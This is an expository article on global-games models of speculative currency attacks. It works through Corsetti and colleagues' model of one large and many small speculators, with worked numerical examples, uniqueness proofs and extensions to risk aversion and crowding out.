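# Large and Small Speculators in Global Games: Simultaneous Moves, Sequential Moves and Precise Information

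## Speculative attacks as a coordination problem with private information

A speculative attack on a currency is heavy selling by traders who expect a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate, and their sales may force it to do so. Success depends on how weak the country's position is and on how many traders take part, so each trader has to guess at both. Economists model this as a global game, a coordination game in which the players see the state of the world only through noisy private signals. In the simplest versions, all the traders are tiny and alike. In *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) asked what happens when one of them is large. The financier George Soros's public quarrel with the prime minister of Malaysia had made the question topical during the Asian crisis of the late 1990s.

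### What an attacker stands to gain and lose

A currency peg is a central bank's commitment to exchange its own currency for another, usually the dollar, at a fixed price. To maintain the peg, the bank must buy its currency from anyone who wants to sell, using its foreign reserves. A trader who expects the peg to fail can sell the currency short by borrowing it, selling it at the pegged price, and buying it back later to repay the loan.

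Suppose the peg is one peso to the dollar. A trader borrows 100 pesos and sells them for 100 dollars. If the bank then abandons the peg and the peso drops to 90 cents, the trader buys back the 100 pesos for 90 dollars and has 10 dollars left. Whether or not the peg fails, the trader pays dealing costs and any interest on the peso loan beyond what the dollars earn, say 4 dollars in all. So a successful attack earns 6 dollars, a failed one loses 4, and staying out earns nothing. Corsetti and colleagues measure payoffs and costs as fractions of the gross gain, here 10 dollars. The cost of attack, t, is then 0.4, success pays 1 − t = 0.6 and failure pays −t = −0.4.

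"Large and Small Speculators in Global Games" uses θ for the strength of the country's fundamentals, scaled to be directly comparable with the amount of money attacking the peg. If all speculative funds count as 1, the peg fails exactly when the mass of attackers is at least θ. The paper does not model the central bank's decision, but it suggests picturing a bank that defends the peg until its reserves fall to some critical level. The stronger the fundamentals, the lower the bank sets this level, so it is willing to spend more reserves and a larger attack is needed to break the peg.

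If θ ≤ 0, the peg fails even if nobody attacks, and if θ > 1, it holds even if everybody does. In between, a trader's profit from attacking depends on who else attacks.

### Two equilibria when everyone knows θ

Let θ be 0.5, let every trader know it, and let every trader be too small to affect the outcome alone. Half of the funds must then move against the peg to break it. With t = 0.4, one trader's payoffs are these:

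| | All the others attack | None of the others attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

If all the others attack, the peg fails and the remaining trader does best to join them. If none of them attacks, the peg holds and a lone attacker loses 0.4. "Everybody attacks" and "nobody attacks" are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that no trader can gain by changing only his own action. The same is true at any θ above 0 and up to 1. Even at θ = 0.05, where a twentieth of the funds would break the peg, "nobody attacks" is an equilibrium because no single trader has that much.

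This can explain crises that arrive without any visible change in the economy, because traders' expectation of an attack can be enough to cause one. In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, Obstfeld (1995) attributed the possibility of several equilibria to the discomfort that speculation causes a government, and gave the example of a country where high unemployment can bring on a self-fulfilling crisis.

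This account does not explain why expectations shift when they do. Morris and Shin (1998) made this point in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, observing that several pegs of the early 1990s had been ripe for attack for a year or more before they fell. The theory also offers little policy guidance. If a tax on currency trades, for example, raises t from 0.4 to 0.5, there are still two equilibria at θ = 0.5, and the theory gives a government no way to tell whether the tax has made an attack less likely. Morris and Shin (2001) added in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* that if expectations can settle anywhere, the theory cannot explain why crises strike weak economies more often than strong ones. They blamed two simplifying assumptions that economists had adopted for convenience, that the fundamentals are common knowledge and that in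 equilibrium each trader is certain what the others will do. Together, these assumptions let beliefs and actions line up perfectly around either outcome.

Even sensible traders may not settle on the equilibrium that pays them best. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) illustrate this with a bet. You win 10,000 dollars if another person, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and lose 90,000 if that person declines. Both of you gain if both accept, but they thought many people would hesitate, even after a chance to talk. The other person's choice is itself a risk, and a theory of which equilibrium occurs ought to explain where that risk comes from.

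### Why a little noise changes so much

The derivation comes from van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a class of possible games, and each player observes them with some error. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the error shrinks to zero, players who repeatedly eliminate dominated strategies arrive at a single outcome.

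In their standard example, as Morris and Shin (2000) retell it in the survey *Global Games*, two people decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other invests too and θ − 1 if not; staying out pays 0. When both know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria. In the version with private information, each sees only a signal equal to θ plus a small normally distributed error, and invests only if the signal is above a common cutoff. A player whose signal is at the cutoff thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, so she expects investing to pay the cutoff minus ½. She is indifferent only if the cutoff is ½. Each player therefore invests if her signal is above ½ and stays out if it is below, however small the error.

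An error of a hundredth of a point matters even to a trader who can see that θ is nowhere near the edges, because it prevents common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Morris and Shin traced how noise interrupts this sequence. Suppose every signal lies within 0.01 of the true θ, and a trader sees 0.5. She knows that θ is at least 0.49, so the peg would survive if nobody attacked. She also knows that no other trader has a signal below 0.48, so all of them know that θ is at least 0.47. Each further layer of "everyone knows that" lowers this bound by 0.02. The bound is still just above zero after 25 layers and falls below zero at the 26th. If the noise is only 0.001, the bound falls below zero at the 251st layer. More accurate signals add layers, but as long as there is any noise the number of layers is finite,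 so it is never common knowledge that the peg could survive without an attack.

That remote possibility matters because below zero a trader attacks regardless of what she expects the others to do. Because she is certain to attack, traders with slightly higher signals have a reason to attack too, and the same reasoning then applies to traders with still higher signals. After defining the currency game, we can follow this reasoning round by round.

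### The model

In Corsetti and colleagues' model, a single large trader can take a short position of up to λ, a number between 0 and 1, and a continuum of individually negligible small traders holds the remaining 1 − λ of speculative funds. Everyone faces the same cost t and the same payoffs of 1 − t, −t and 0, and the peg fails if and only if the combined mass of attackers is at least θ. All traders decide independently and, for now, simultaneously.

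Nobody sees θ. Small trader i sees

x = θ + σε,

and the large trader sees

y = θ + τη.

Here ε and η are random errors with mean zero and smooth, symmetric distributions. Their cumulative distribution functions are F and G, respectively (so F(z) is the probability that ε is at most z). Each small trader draws her own ε, independently of the others and of η. The constants σ and τ set the amount of noise. A small σ means small traders have precise information, and the ratio of σ to τ measures how well informed the large trader is relative to a typical small one. The large trader need not be better informed, though a fund with a research department and good contacts might well be.

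A trader's strategy specifies an action for every signal he might receive. The relevant strategies are trigger strategies, in which a trader attacks if his signal is below a cutoff (x* for small traders, y* for the large one) and otherwise stays out.

Before the signals arrive, every value of θ on the real line is equally likely. This prior is called improper because a constant density over the whole line integrates to infinity, so it isn't a true probability distribution. This causes no problem here because traders act only after seeing a signal, and their beliefs are then proper probability distributions. A small trader with signal x believes that θ is distributed around x with density (1/σ)f((θ − x)/σ), where f is the density of the noise ε.

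The uniform prior makes the traders' beliefs depend only on their signals. If they all started from a shared view that θ was probably around 0.8, a trader who saw 0.5 would adjust her estimate upward, and she would know that the others were adjusting toward the same number. A shared prior like this works like a public announcement. The uniform prior is also a fair approximation to more realistic cases when signals are precise. Morris and Shin show in their survey that under any smooth prior, the traders' beliefs about one another approach the uniform-prior ones as signals become precise. When signals are less precise, assuming a uniform prior is a real restriction. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) note in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* that with the same payoffs and a bell-shaped prior, the equilibrium is unique only if private signals are precise enough relative to the prior.

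### Small traders only

Set λ = 0, so that the small traders hold all the funds. Suppose each attacks when her signal is below x*. At a given θ, the share of traders with signals below x* is F((x* − θ)/σ). Since there is a continuum of them with independent errors, this is the actual share and not just an average. It falls as θ rises, whereas the mass needed to break the peg is θ itself and so rises. The two meet at one critical state, θ*, where the attack is just large enough:

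F((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*.

This is the critical-mass condition. The peg fails at θ* and below, and holds above it.

The cutoff must also be worth using. A trader with signal x* succeeds if θ turns out to be at most θ*, and given her signal the probability of that is F((θ* − x*)/σ). Success brings a gross gain of 1, and the attack costs t either way. She is indifferent, as the trader on the margin has to be, when

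F((θ* − x*)/σ) = t.

This is the cutoff condition. The expressions inside F in the two conditions are the same number with opposite signs. For a symmetric distribution F(−z) = 1 − F(z), so if one condition gives t, the left-hand side of the other must be 1 − t. Hence

θ* = 1 − t.

To find the cutoff, apply the inverse of F to the cutoff condition, which gives θ* − x* = σF⁻¹(t), and therefore

x* = 1 − t − σF⁻¹(t).

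With t = 0.4, the peg fails when θ is at most 0.6 and survives when θ is higher. If the errors are standard normal and σ = 0.01, the cutoff signal x* is about 0.6025. This is slightly above θ* = 0.6 because a trader gains more from a successful attack than she loses from a failed one, so the marginal trader attacks even though her best guess is that the peg will narrowly hold. As σ shrinks, x* approaches 0.6.

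The critical state θ* does not depend on the amount of noise or the shape of F, because under a uniform prior a trader's signal contains no information about her rank among the others. As Morris and Shin show, she regards the share of traders with signals lower than hers as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the trader exactly at x*, that share is the mass of attackers. The attack succeeds if this mass is at least θ*, which has probability 1 − θ*. Setting this probability equal to the cost t gives θ* = 1 − t.

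Morris and Shin originally got this step wrong. In their 1998 article, the marginal trader gives success and failure equal chances when noise is small. They inferred that with precise information the amount of money available to speculators has no effect on when a peg falls, so capital controls would do little. Heinemann (2000), in a comment also titled *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, found that the proof ignored how the cutoff and the critical state change with the noise. The correct probability of success is one minus the critical mass. This probability is 0.4 in the example here, and it is one half only when an attack needs half the funds to succeed. The critical mass therefore matters even when everyone is well informed, and capital controls that raise it protect the peg. The error did not affect the uniqueness of the equilibrium, and Morris and Shin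 acknowledged the correction in their survey.

The argument so far has assumed trigger strategies, but no other strategies can survive. Suppose signals are spread evenly within 0.1 of θ, again with t = 0.4. A trader who sees 0.02 assigns probability 0.4 to θ ≤ 0, where the peg fails without an attack. Anyone with a lower signal therefore attacks, whatever she expects the others to do. At θ = 0.1, signals run from 0 to 0.2, so at least a tenth of all traders attack, which is just enough to break the peg. The peg must therefore fail at every θ up to 0.1, and every trader with a signal below 0.12, knowing this, attacks. The same reasoning works downward from high signals, starting with traders who see signals above 1.02 and stay out even if they expect everyone else to attack.

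| Round of reasoning | Certain to attack below | Certain to stay out above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 1.020 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.898 |
| 4 | 0.273 | 0.851 |
| 10 | 0.504 | 0.698 |
| 20 | 0.601 | 0.633 |

The two columns converge on 0.62, the x* that the formula gives for this noise, and the critical state is again 0.6. A game is dominance solvable if repeatedly removing strategies that cannot be best replies leaves only one strategy profile. With less noise, each round moves the bounds less, so convergence takes more rounds. With no noise, the process stops after the first round with the bounds at 0 and 1, and both equilibria remain between them.

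Few real traders reason through twenty rounds, and the theory does not strictly require it. A trader who assumed that the share of others attacking could be anything between 0 and 1, and chose her best action accordingly, would reach the same cutoff in the limit of precise signals. Uniqueness does not depend on a particular bell curve either. *Speculative Attacks* (Heinemann and Illing, 2000) extended it to a broader class of error distributions. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, proved that there is also a single outcome, as noise vanishes, with any number of players and actions, provided that a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the rest. In that more general setting, however, the outcome may depend on the fine structure of the noise. The small-trader game's independence from F holds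 for a market of identical traders and may not hold when there is a large trader.

Because the equilibrium is unique, the policy question has a definite answer. Raising t from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the critical state from 0.6 to 0.5, so a peg with fundamentals of 0.55 that would have fallen now survives.

### One trader with all the funds

At the other extreme λ = 1, and one trader controls everything. He has nobody to coordinate with. If he attacks, the mass of attackers is 1 and the peg fails whenever θ is at most 1, so the critical-mass condition drops out and only his own cutoff remains. Given signal y, the probability that θ is at most 1 is G((1 − y)/τ). He attacks when this is at least t, and is indifferent when (1 − y)/τ = G⁻¹(t), which gives

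y* = 1 − τG⁻¹(t).

As τ goes to zero, y* goes to 1. The cutoff is below 1 only when t is above one half, though Corsetti and colleagues remark that it is smaller than one. At t = 0.4, with standard normal errors and τ = 0.01, it is about 1.0025. It exceeds 1 for the same reason that x* lay above θ*, which is that the large trader has more to gain than to lose and so will attack on a borderline signal.

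The large trader's errors now matter only when θ is close to 1. With those numbers, he attacks and breaks the peg with a probability of about 90% at θ = 0.99 and about 99% at θ = 0.98, and at lower θ he almost always does so. The peg therefore fails at almost every θ below 1, whereas small traders with the same total funds would break it only for θ up to 0.6.

Suppose θ = 0.8. The small traders have enough money to bring the peg down, and each would earn 0.6 if they all attacked. With precise signals nearly all of them know this, but they stay out because each fears that too many others will. The single trader attacks and profits. More generally, the peg survives the small traders but not the single trader when θ is between 1 − t and 1, a range of width t. In this range, the small traders' failure to coordinate hurts them and benefits the central bank. Better information does not remove the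 range, because although precise signals resolve the single trader's only uncertainty, which is about θ, a small trader on the margin is just as unsure how many others will attack when σ is 0.001 as when it is 0.1.

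## Equilibrium when all traders move at the same time

Between these extremes, a large trader holds a share λ of the funds and many small traders hold the rest. Each small trader must guess what the large trader and the other small traders will do, and the large trader must guess how many small traders will attack. Corsetti and colleagues proved that this game also has exactly one equilibrium, at any level of noise.

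### Two critical states

Suppose the small traders attack when their signals are below x*. Since they now hold only 1 − λ of the funds, their attack at strength θ has size (1 − λ)F((x* − θ)/σ). As in the market of small traders, it is just large enough at a single point. Call it θL, the lower critical state:

(1 − λ)F((x* − θL)/σ) = θL.

If the large trader attacks too, he adds λ to the total at every θ. The attack is then just large enough at the upper critical state, θH:

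λ + (1 − λ)F((x* − θH)/σ) = θH.

When θ is at or below θL, the small traders break the peg whatever the large trader does. When θ is above θL and at most θH, the peg falls if and only if he attacks. Above θH, it survives even if he attacks. θL cannot exceed 1 − λ, because the small traders have only 1 − λ to spend. θH cannot be lower than λ, because the large trader can break the peg by himself when θ is at or below λ.

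Suppose again that t = 0.4 and that signals are spread evenly within 0.1 of θ. The large trader holds λ = 0.3 of the funds and has a signal with the same spread as everyone else's. If the small traders' cutoff were 0.5, θL would be about 0.467 and θH about 0.533. The gap is only 0.067, much smaller than the large trader's 0.3, because the share of small traders who attack falls quickly as the peg gets stronger, from two thirds at θL to one third at θH.

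### The two cutoffs

If the large trader attacks, his own money is part of the attack, so he succeeds exactly when θ is at most θH. Given a signal y, the probability of this is G((θH − y)/τ). He is indifferent when it equals the cost of attack:

G((θH − y*)/τ) = t, or y* = θH − τG⁻¹(t).

In the example, y* is 0.02 above θH. The lower critical state does not appear in the large trader's condition because he earns the same whether he caused the collapse or it would have happened anyway.

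A small trader's attack can succeed in two ways. The fundamentals may be weak enough for the small traders to succeed alone, or they may lie between θL and θH and the large trader may attack. At a given θ he attacks with probability G((y* − θ)/τ), and his error is independent of hers, so she can weight each θ between the critical states by this probability. She is indifferent at x* when

F((θL − x*)/σ) + ∫ (1/σ)f((θ − x*)/σ) G((y* − θ)/τ) dθ = t,

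where the integral runs from θL to θH. The first term is the chance that the small traders need no help, and the second is the chance that they need the large trader and get him.

These four conditions have four unknowns, θL, θH, y* and x*. They are circular, since the critical states depend on the small traders' cutoff, the large trader's cutoff depends on θH, and the small traders' cutoff depends on the other three unknowns. A system like this could easily have several solutions.

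### Why only one pair of cutoffs works

To show that it has only one, measure how far each critical state lies from the marginal small trader's signal, in units of her noise:

δL = (θL − x*)/σ and δH = (θH − x*)/σ.

Because F is symmetric, the definitions of the critical states become

x* = (1 − λ)(1 − F(δL)) − σδL,

x* = λ + (1 − λ)(1 − F(δH)) − σδH.

In each equation the right-hand side falls as δ rises. A higher x* therefore goes with a lower δL and a lower δH.

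When the small traders raise their cutoff, they can break stronger pegs, so the critical states θL and θH rise. But a stronger peg also takes more attackers to break, so the critical states rise by less than the cutoff. In the example, raising the cutoff by 0.1 raises each critical state by about 0.078. The marginal trader's signal is then higher relative to both critical states, so she has less reason to expect the attack to succeed.

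Writing her condition in the new variables makes this precise. Substitute the formula for y* and let r = σ/τ be the relative precision of the large trader's signal. The condition becomes

F(δL) + ∫ f(z)G(r(δH − z) − G⁻¹(t)) dz = t,

with the integral running from δL to δH. The left-hand side is her chance of success. It rises with δL, because at some strengths where she needed the large trader she no longer does. It also rises with δH, which adds strengths at which an attack can succeed and makes the large trader more likely to attack at the others. Since both δL and δH fall as x* rises, her chance of success falls too. It falls continuously from nearly 1, when x* is very low, to nearly 0, when x* is very high, and so it equals t exactly once.

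| Small traders' cutoff | θL | θH | Marginal trader's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.589 |
| 0.60 | 0.544 | 0.611 | 0.478 |
| 0.67 | 0.599 | 0.666 | 0.400 |
| 0.70 | 0.622 | 0.689 | 0.367 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the marginal small trader has a 59% chance of success. She needs only 40% to attack, so she would also attack on a higher signal. At a cutoff of 0.7, her chance is below 40%. The small traders' equilibrium cutoff is x* = 0.67, and the large trader's is then y* ≈ 0.686.

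If the errors are uniformly distributed, one can solve for x* by hand. For most other distributions, x* has a formula only in the limit of very precise signals.

### Eliminating every other strategy

The analysis so far has assumed that every trader follows a trigger strategy. Corsetti and colleagues rule out other strategies, such as attacking on middling signals and staying out on low ones, by the same round-by-round reasoning that worked for small traders alone.

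Let u(x, x̂) be a small trader's chance of success when her signal is x, all the other small traders use the cutoff x̂, and the large trader plays his best response to x̂. This chance falls as x rises, because a higher signal means that the peg is probably stronger. It rises with x̂, because a higher cutoff among the other small traders raises θL and θH, and the large trader responds to a higher θH by raising his own cutoff.

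As before, there is some x₀ below which a small trader attacks even if she expects nobody to join her. The large trader knows this, so he attacks at least whenever his signal is below his best response to x₀. The most pessimistic belief a small trader can hold, given this reasoning, is that the others attack only where they are certain to. Because u rises with x̂, any other belief consistent with the reasoning would make attacking look better to her. Because u falls with x, even the most pessimistic small trader attacks when her signal is below x₁, where u(x₁, x₀) = t, but above x₁ she might not.

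This x₁ is higher than x₀. If x₁ replaces x₀, the second fact gives a still higher x₂, and so on. The sequence increases to the lowest solution of u(x, x) = t.

The argument from above starts with very high signals, at which no small trader attacks. The most optimistic trader now assumes that the others attack at every signal where attacking has not yet been ruled out. By the same two facts, the bound falls round by round to the highest solution of u(x, x) = t. This equation is the marginal trader's condition, and its only solution is x*, so the lowest and highest solutions are the same and only the trigger strategy at x* survives. The large trader's best response to it is the trigger strategy at y*.

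In the example, the bounds move like this:

| Round | Small traders certain to attack below | Large trader certain to attack below | Small traders certain to stay out above | Large trader certain to stay out above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.320 | 1.020 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.304 | 0.401 | 0.942 | 0.897 |
| 3 | 0.385 | 0.464 | 0.881 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 0.449 | 0.513 | 0.834 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.621 | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
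| 20 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.673 | 0.688 |

With small traders only, the second round raised the lower bound from 0.02 to 0.12. With a large trader, it raises the bound to 0.304. The large trader can break any peg of strength 0.3 or less alone, so he attacks on signals below 0.32 whatever he expects the others to do. The small traders know this, and most of them no longer have to worry about whether other small traders will attack when their own signals are that low.

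Morris and Shin's 1998 proof does not carry over directly to this game because it relies on all speculators being identical. When they are, one cutoff describes the whole market, and a trader can find it by supposing that everyone else uses the same cutoff as she does. Here the large trader has different funds and perhaps different information, and his cutoff generally differs from that of the small traders. Corsetti and colleagues solve this problem by building his best response into u, which leaves the small traders' cutoff as the only unknown.

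More generally, the argument works because the game is supermodular, which means that when one player chooses a higher action, the others gain more from choosing higher actions too. Here the higher action is attacking, and one trader's attack makes attacking more worthwhile for the rest. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, explain that such a game always has a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and that every strategy surviving the elimination of dominated ones lies between them. If these two equilibria coincide, the game is dominance solvable, whether or not the players are alike.

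Private information adds the requirement that a trader with a lower signal think the peg is weaker and the others' signals are lower too. This holds under the uniform prior because moving her signal down by 0.1 moves her beliefs about θ and the other signals down by 0.1. The highest and lowest equilibria then consist of trigger strategies, so the equilibrium is unique if only one equilibrium in trigger strategies exists.

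Supermodularity does not guarantee that the highest and lowest equilibria coincide. The game in which everyone knows θ is also supermodular, but everybody attacks in its highest equilibrium and nobody attacks in its lowest. According to Vives and Vravosinos, the two coincide when others' actions do not affect a player's choice too strongly, which happens when the player is very uncertain about what the others will do. Corsetti and colleagues' proof uses the uniform prior to cover any σ and τ, whereas the theorem of Frankel and colleagues requires the noise to vanish.

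### How a large trader makes small traders bolder

The small traders' cutoff rises from 0.62 when they hold all the funds to 0.67 when a large trader is in the market. They attack on stronger signals because of what they expect him to do, not what he reveals, since they cannot see his move.

In the earlier market of small traders, the marginal trader at 0.62 had a 40% chance of success. Suppose now that one trader controls 30% of the funds and, for the moment, that the remaining small traders keep their cutoff of 0.62. Because they have less money, they can break the peg by themselves only up to θ = 0.56, down from 0.6. This alone would cut the marginal trader's chance of success to 20%. But with the large trader's help, an attack can succeed at any θ up to 0.627. The marginal trader assigns a probability of one third to θ being between 0.56 and 0.627, and the large trader attacks in about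 77% of those cases on average, which adds nearly 26 percentage points. Her chance of success is therefore about 46%, more than the 40% she needs.

She would therefore attack on signals up to about 0.631. Since every small trader reasons this way, their common cutoff rises. This raises θL and θH and makes the large trader more willing to attack. The process ends at x* = 0.67.

The large trader's 30% is more useful to her than the same money spread over many small traders, because it all moves at once and she knows whether she will commit it. At θ = 0.6, small traders with a cutoff of 0.62 would commit 60% of their funds, so those holding 0.3 between them would contribute 0.18. The large trader, responding to the same cutoff, commits the full 0.3 with a probability of about 73%.

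Corsetti and colleagues attribute the added danger to the peg mainly to the change in the small traders' behaviour, and less to the large trader's market power. In the example, the strongest peg that could fall with small traders only had θ = 0.6. Adding the large trader raises this to 0.627 if the small traders keep their old cutoff, and to 0.666 once all the traders have adjusted to each other, so more than half of the increase comes from the adjustment. In other cases, the size of the increase depends on the large trader's size and the relative precision of his information.

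### Traders who lose from a devaluation

All this assumes that every speculator gains when the peg falls. Corsetti and colleagues call this assumption crucial and give the example of an American pension fund that owns shares in the country under attack. The fund would prefer no attack, but it would join one that looked likely enough to succeed.

How much this matters to the proof depends on how much the fund stands to lose. Let D be the loss that a devaluation inflicts on its shares, as a fraction of the gross gain from its short position, and ask how its reason to attack changes as more small traders join in:

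| Small traders' attack | Effect of the fund's attack | Fund's gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Too small even with the fund | None | −t |
| Large enough only with the fund | Breaks the peg | 1 − D − t |
| Large enough without the fund | None | 1 − t |

If D is 1 or less, the fund's gain from attacking never falls as more small traders join. Its cutoff still rises with theirs, though by less, and the proof still holds. If D is greater than 1, the fund's gain from attacking is lowest in the middle row. As the small traders' attack grows, it can reach the point where the fund's own sales would break the peg and cost the fund more than it earns. The fund then has reason to hold back exactly when the small traders need its sales to break the peg, so the game is no longer supermodular.

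### Choosing how much to sell

The model also lets each trader choose only between attacking with everything and staying out. This restriction does not affect a trader who cares only about expected profit. If the large trader expects to profit from selling part of λ, selling more raises both his chance of success and his winnings if he succeeds, so he will sell all of it. This assumes that his sales do not move the price against him.

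Risk aversion makes a bigger difference. Guimaraes and Morris (2007), in *Risk and wealth in a model of self-fulfilling currency attacks*, let a continuum of traders take positions of any size, long or short. Under a uniform prior, the equilibrium is still unique and does not depend on the shape of the noise. They then studied the range of θ in which the peg could either fall or survive if everyone knew θ. In that range, when attacking is cheap relative to the possible gain, risk-neutral traders almost always bring the peg down, much as in the all-or-nothing model. If the traders' relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how reluctant people are to gamble with a given share of their wealth, is above 1, the peg falls less than half the time, and with extreme risk aversion it hardly ever falls.

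Risk aversion has no such effect when everyone knows θ, because in either equilibrium each trader is certain of the outcome. With private signals, the marginal trader does not know whether the attack will succeed, and a risk-averse one will stake less on it. So the equilibrium is still unique when traders choose the size of their positions, but the all-or-nothing model probably overstates how often pegs fall. Guimaraes and Morris's model has no large trader. A risk-averse large trader might commit only part of his funds, and θH would then depend on how much he committed.

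### When speculators compete for the gains

In the basic model, an attacker earns the same whether half the market joins her or all of it. In practice, many short sellers buying the currency back at once push up its price, which reduces their profits. Bunsupha and Ahuja (2018), in *Competing to Coordinate*, add this effect to a market of small traders.

The trader in the earlier example sells 100 pesos for 100 dollars and pays 4 dollars in costs. Suppose the peso would fall to 90 cents if almost nobody had to buy it back, but repurchases raise its price steadily with the share of speculators who attack, up to 98 cents if they all do. If everyone attacks, the peg breaks, but each trader earns only 2 dollars before costs and so loses 2 dollars overall. Attacking is profitable only if fewer than three quarters of the traders take part.

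This removes the starting point of the elimination argument, which was that a trader with a very low signal attacks whatever she expects the others to do. She is still sure that the peg will fall, but now she wants to attack only if not too many others do. Bunsupha and Ahuja prove that when crowding out is this strong, no equilibrium exists in which traders attack if their signals are below a cutoff and stay out if they are above it.

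They find a much odder equilibrium, in which nobody attacks above a certain signal. Below it, traders attack on some bands of signals and stay out on others, and the two kinds of band alternate endlessly. In the example, where signals are spread evenly within 0.1 of θ, the attacking bands are 0.15 wide and the others 0.05. No more than three quarters of the traders attack, however low θ is. As signals become precise, the bands get narrower, and behaviour approaches a rule under which each trader with a low enough signal attacks with probability three quarters. The peg now falls only when θ is at most 0.25, compared with 0.6 when the peso stays at 90 cents however many traders buy it back.

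Bunsupha and Ahuja show that this equilibrium is the only one in which the total attack never grows as fundamentals get stronger, but they do not rule out equilibria in which it does. When crowding out is mild enough that an attack by everyone is still profitable, the ordinary cutoff equilibrium returns and is again unique.

How a large trader would behave under strong crowding out is still unclear. Bunsupha and Ahuja model one only as constant outside selling pressure. This pressure lowers everyone's profits but also makes the attack more likely to succeed. They find that the second effect is always larger, so the peg becomes more likely to fall. A large trader who could choose whether to attack would also have to consider how his own repurchases affect the price.

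A global game can have a unique equilibrium even without supermodularity. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* studies games with finitely many players and two actions, in which a player has less reason to act when others do. If the players' payoffs differ in ways that everyone knows, a single equilibrium remains as the noise vanishes, and those differences determine the order of the players' cutoffs. Uniqueness in these games depends on the players being unequal, although inequality made the proof harder in the currency game.

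## Results when all signals become very precise

For most values of λ, σ and τ, one has to find the equilibrium numerically. The problem is much simpler when everyone sees θ almost exactly. Corsetti and colleagues show that if σ and τ both shrink to zero while their ratio r = σ/τ (the large trader's relative precision) tends to a fixed number, a single equation determines when the peg fails. They also show that this equation has a short solution when r is very large or very small.

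### One number decides when the peg fails

The large trader's cutoff is y* = θH − τG⁻¹(t), so it approaches θH as τ shrinks. The small traders' cutoff x* must approach θH too, because a small trader at the cutoff must have a chance of success of exactly t. If x* stayed a fixed distance below θH, she would be almost certain that the peg was weak enough to break and that the large trader would attack, so her chance of success would be close to 1. If x* stayed a fixed distance above θH, her chance would be close to 0.

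So when θ is below θH, almost everyone attacks and the peg fails. When θ is above θH, almost everyone stays out and it survives. This is how it happens in the earlier example, where t = 0.4, the large trader has 30% of the funds, and everyone's errors are evenly spread and equally large:

| Signals lie within this distance of θ | θL | θH | x* | y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.686 |
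| 0.01 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| 0.001 | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 |

As all signals become very precise, the critical state θH changes little and the other three numbers approach it. If H is the distribution function of an observer's beliefs about θ before any signals arrive, the peg fails with a probability of about H(θH).

In this example θL also ends up at 0.664, but that depends on the small traders' funds. Together they have 0.7, enough to break a peg of strength 0.664 if nearly all of them attack. If they had only 0.5, θL could not rise above 0.5, however precise the signals.

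### The equation for θH

Let p be the probability that a small trader at the cutoff assigns to θ being at most θH. In the notation of the previous section, p = F(δH). Because the errors are symmetric, p is also the share of small traders who stay out when θ is exactly θH. The attack at θH therefore consists of the large trader's λ and a share 1 − p of the small traders' funds:

θH = λ + (1 − λ)(1 − p) = 1 − (1 − λ)p.

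It remains to find p. The marginal trader's chance of success must be t, but p can be higher than t, because the large trader may stay out even when θ is below θH. If θ is z units of σ away from her signal, he attacks with probability

G(r(δH − z) − G⁻¹(t)).

At θH, where z = δH, this is 1 − t. It rises as θ falls, and rises faster when r is larger. The amounts of noise now matter only through their ratio.

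The marginal trader's condition now depends on whether the small traders could break a peg close to θH without him.

**If θH is above 1 − λ**, they could not, because they don't have the money. Every success near θH needs the large trader, so δL goes to minus infinity and the condition is

∫ f(z)G(r(δH − z) − G⁻¹(t)) dz = t,

with the integral running from minus infinity to δH. The large trader's size λ does not appear in it.

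**If θH is at most 1 − λ**, the small traders could break a slightly weaker peg alone. The two critical states are then so close together that their definitions have the same limit, which gives

(1 − λ)(1 − F(δL)) = λ + (1 − λ)(1 − F(δH)),

or F(δH) − F(δL) = λ/(1 − λ). This difference is the probability, in the marginal trader's view, that the attack needs the large trader. Her condition becomes

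p − λ/(1 − λ) + ∫ f(z)G(r(δH − z) − G⁻¹(t)) dz = t,

with the integral running from δL to δH. The part before the integral is her chance of not needing him.

One can find which condition applies by solving for p and checking whether θH is above or below 1 − λ. Suppose t = 0.4, the large trader has half of the funds, all errors are normal and r = 1. The condition for θH above 1 − λ gives δH ≈ −0.022 and p ≈ 0.491, so θH ≈ 1 − 0.5 × 0.491 ≈ 0.754. This is above 1 − λ = 0.5, so this condition applies. The marginal trader thinks there is a 49% chance that the peg is weak enough to break with the large trader's help. If it is, the large trader attacks about 81% of the time, which gives her the 40% chance of success she needs.

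If the large trader controls only a tenth of the funds, the other condition applies and gives p ≈ 0.438 and θH ≈ 0.605. The marginal trader now thinks there is a 33% chance that the attack will succeed without him and an 11% chance that it will succeed only if he joins. He joins in about two thirds of the cases where he is needed.

### When the large trader is much better informed

Suppose r tends to infinity, so that the small traders' errors are vastly larger than his. If θ is below θH by even a small fraction of σ, this is many times τ, and he is practically certain to see it and attack. The marginal small trader can therefore treat "θ is at most θH" and "the attack succeeds" as the same event. She needs its probability to be t, so p = t and

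θH = 1 − (1 − λ)t = 1 − t + λt.

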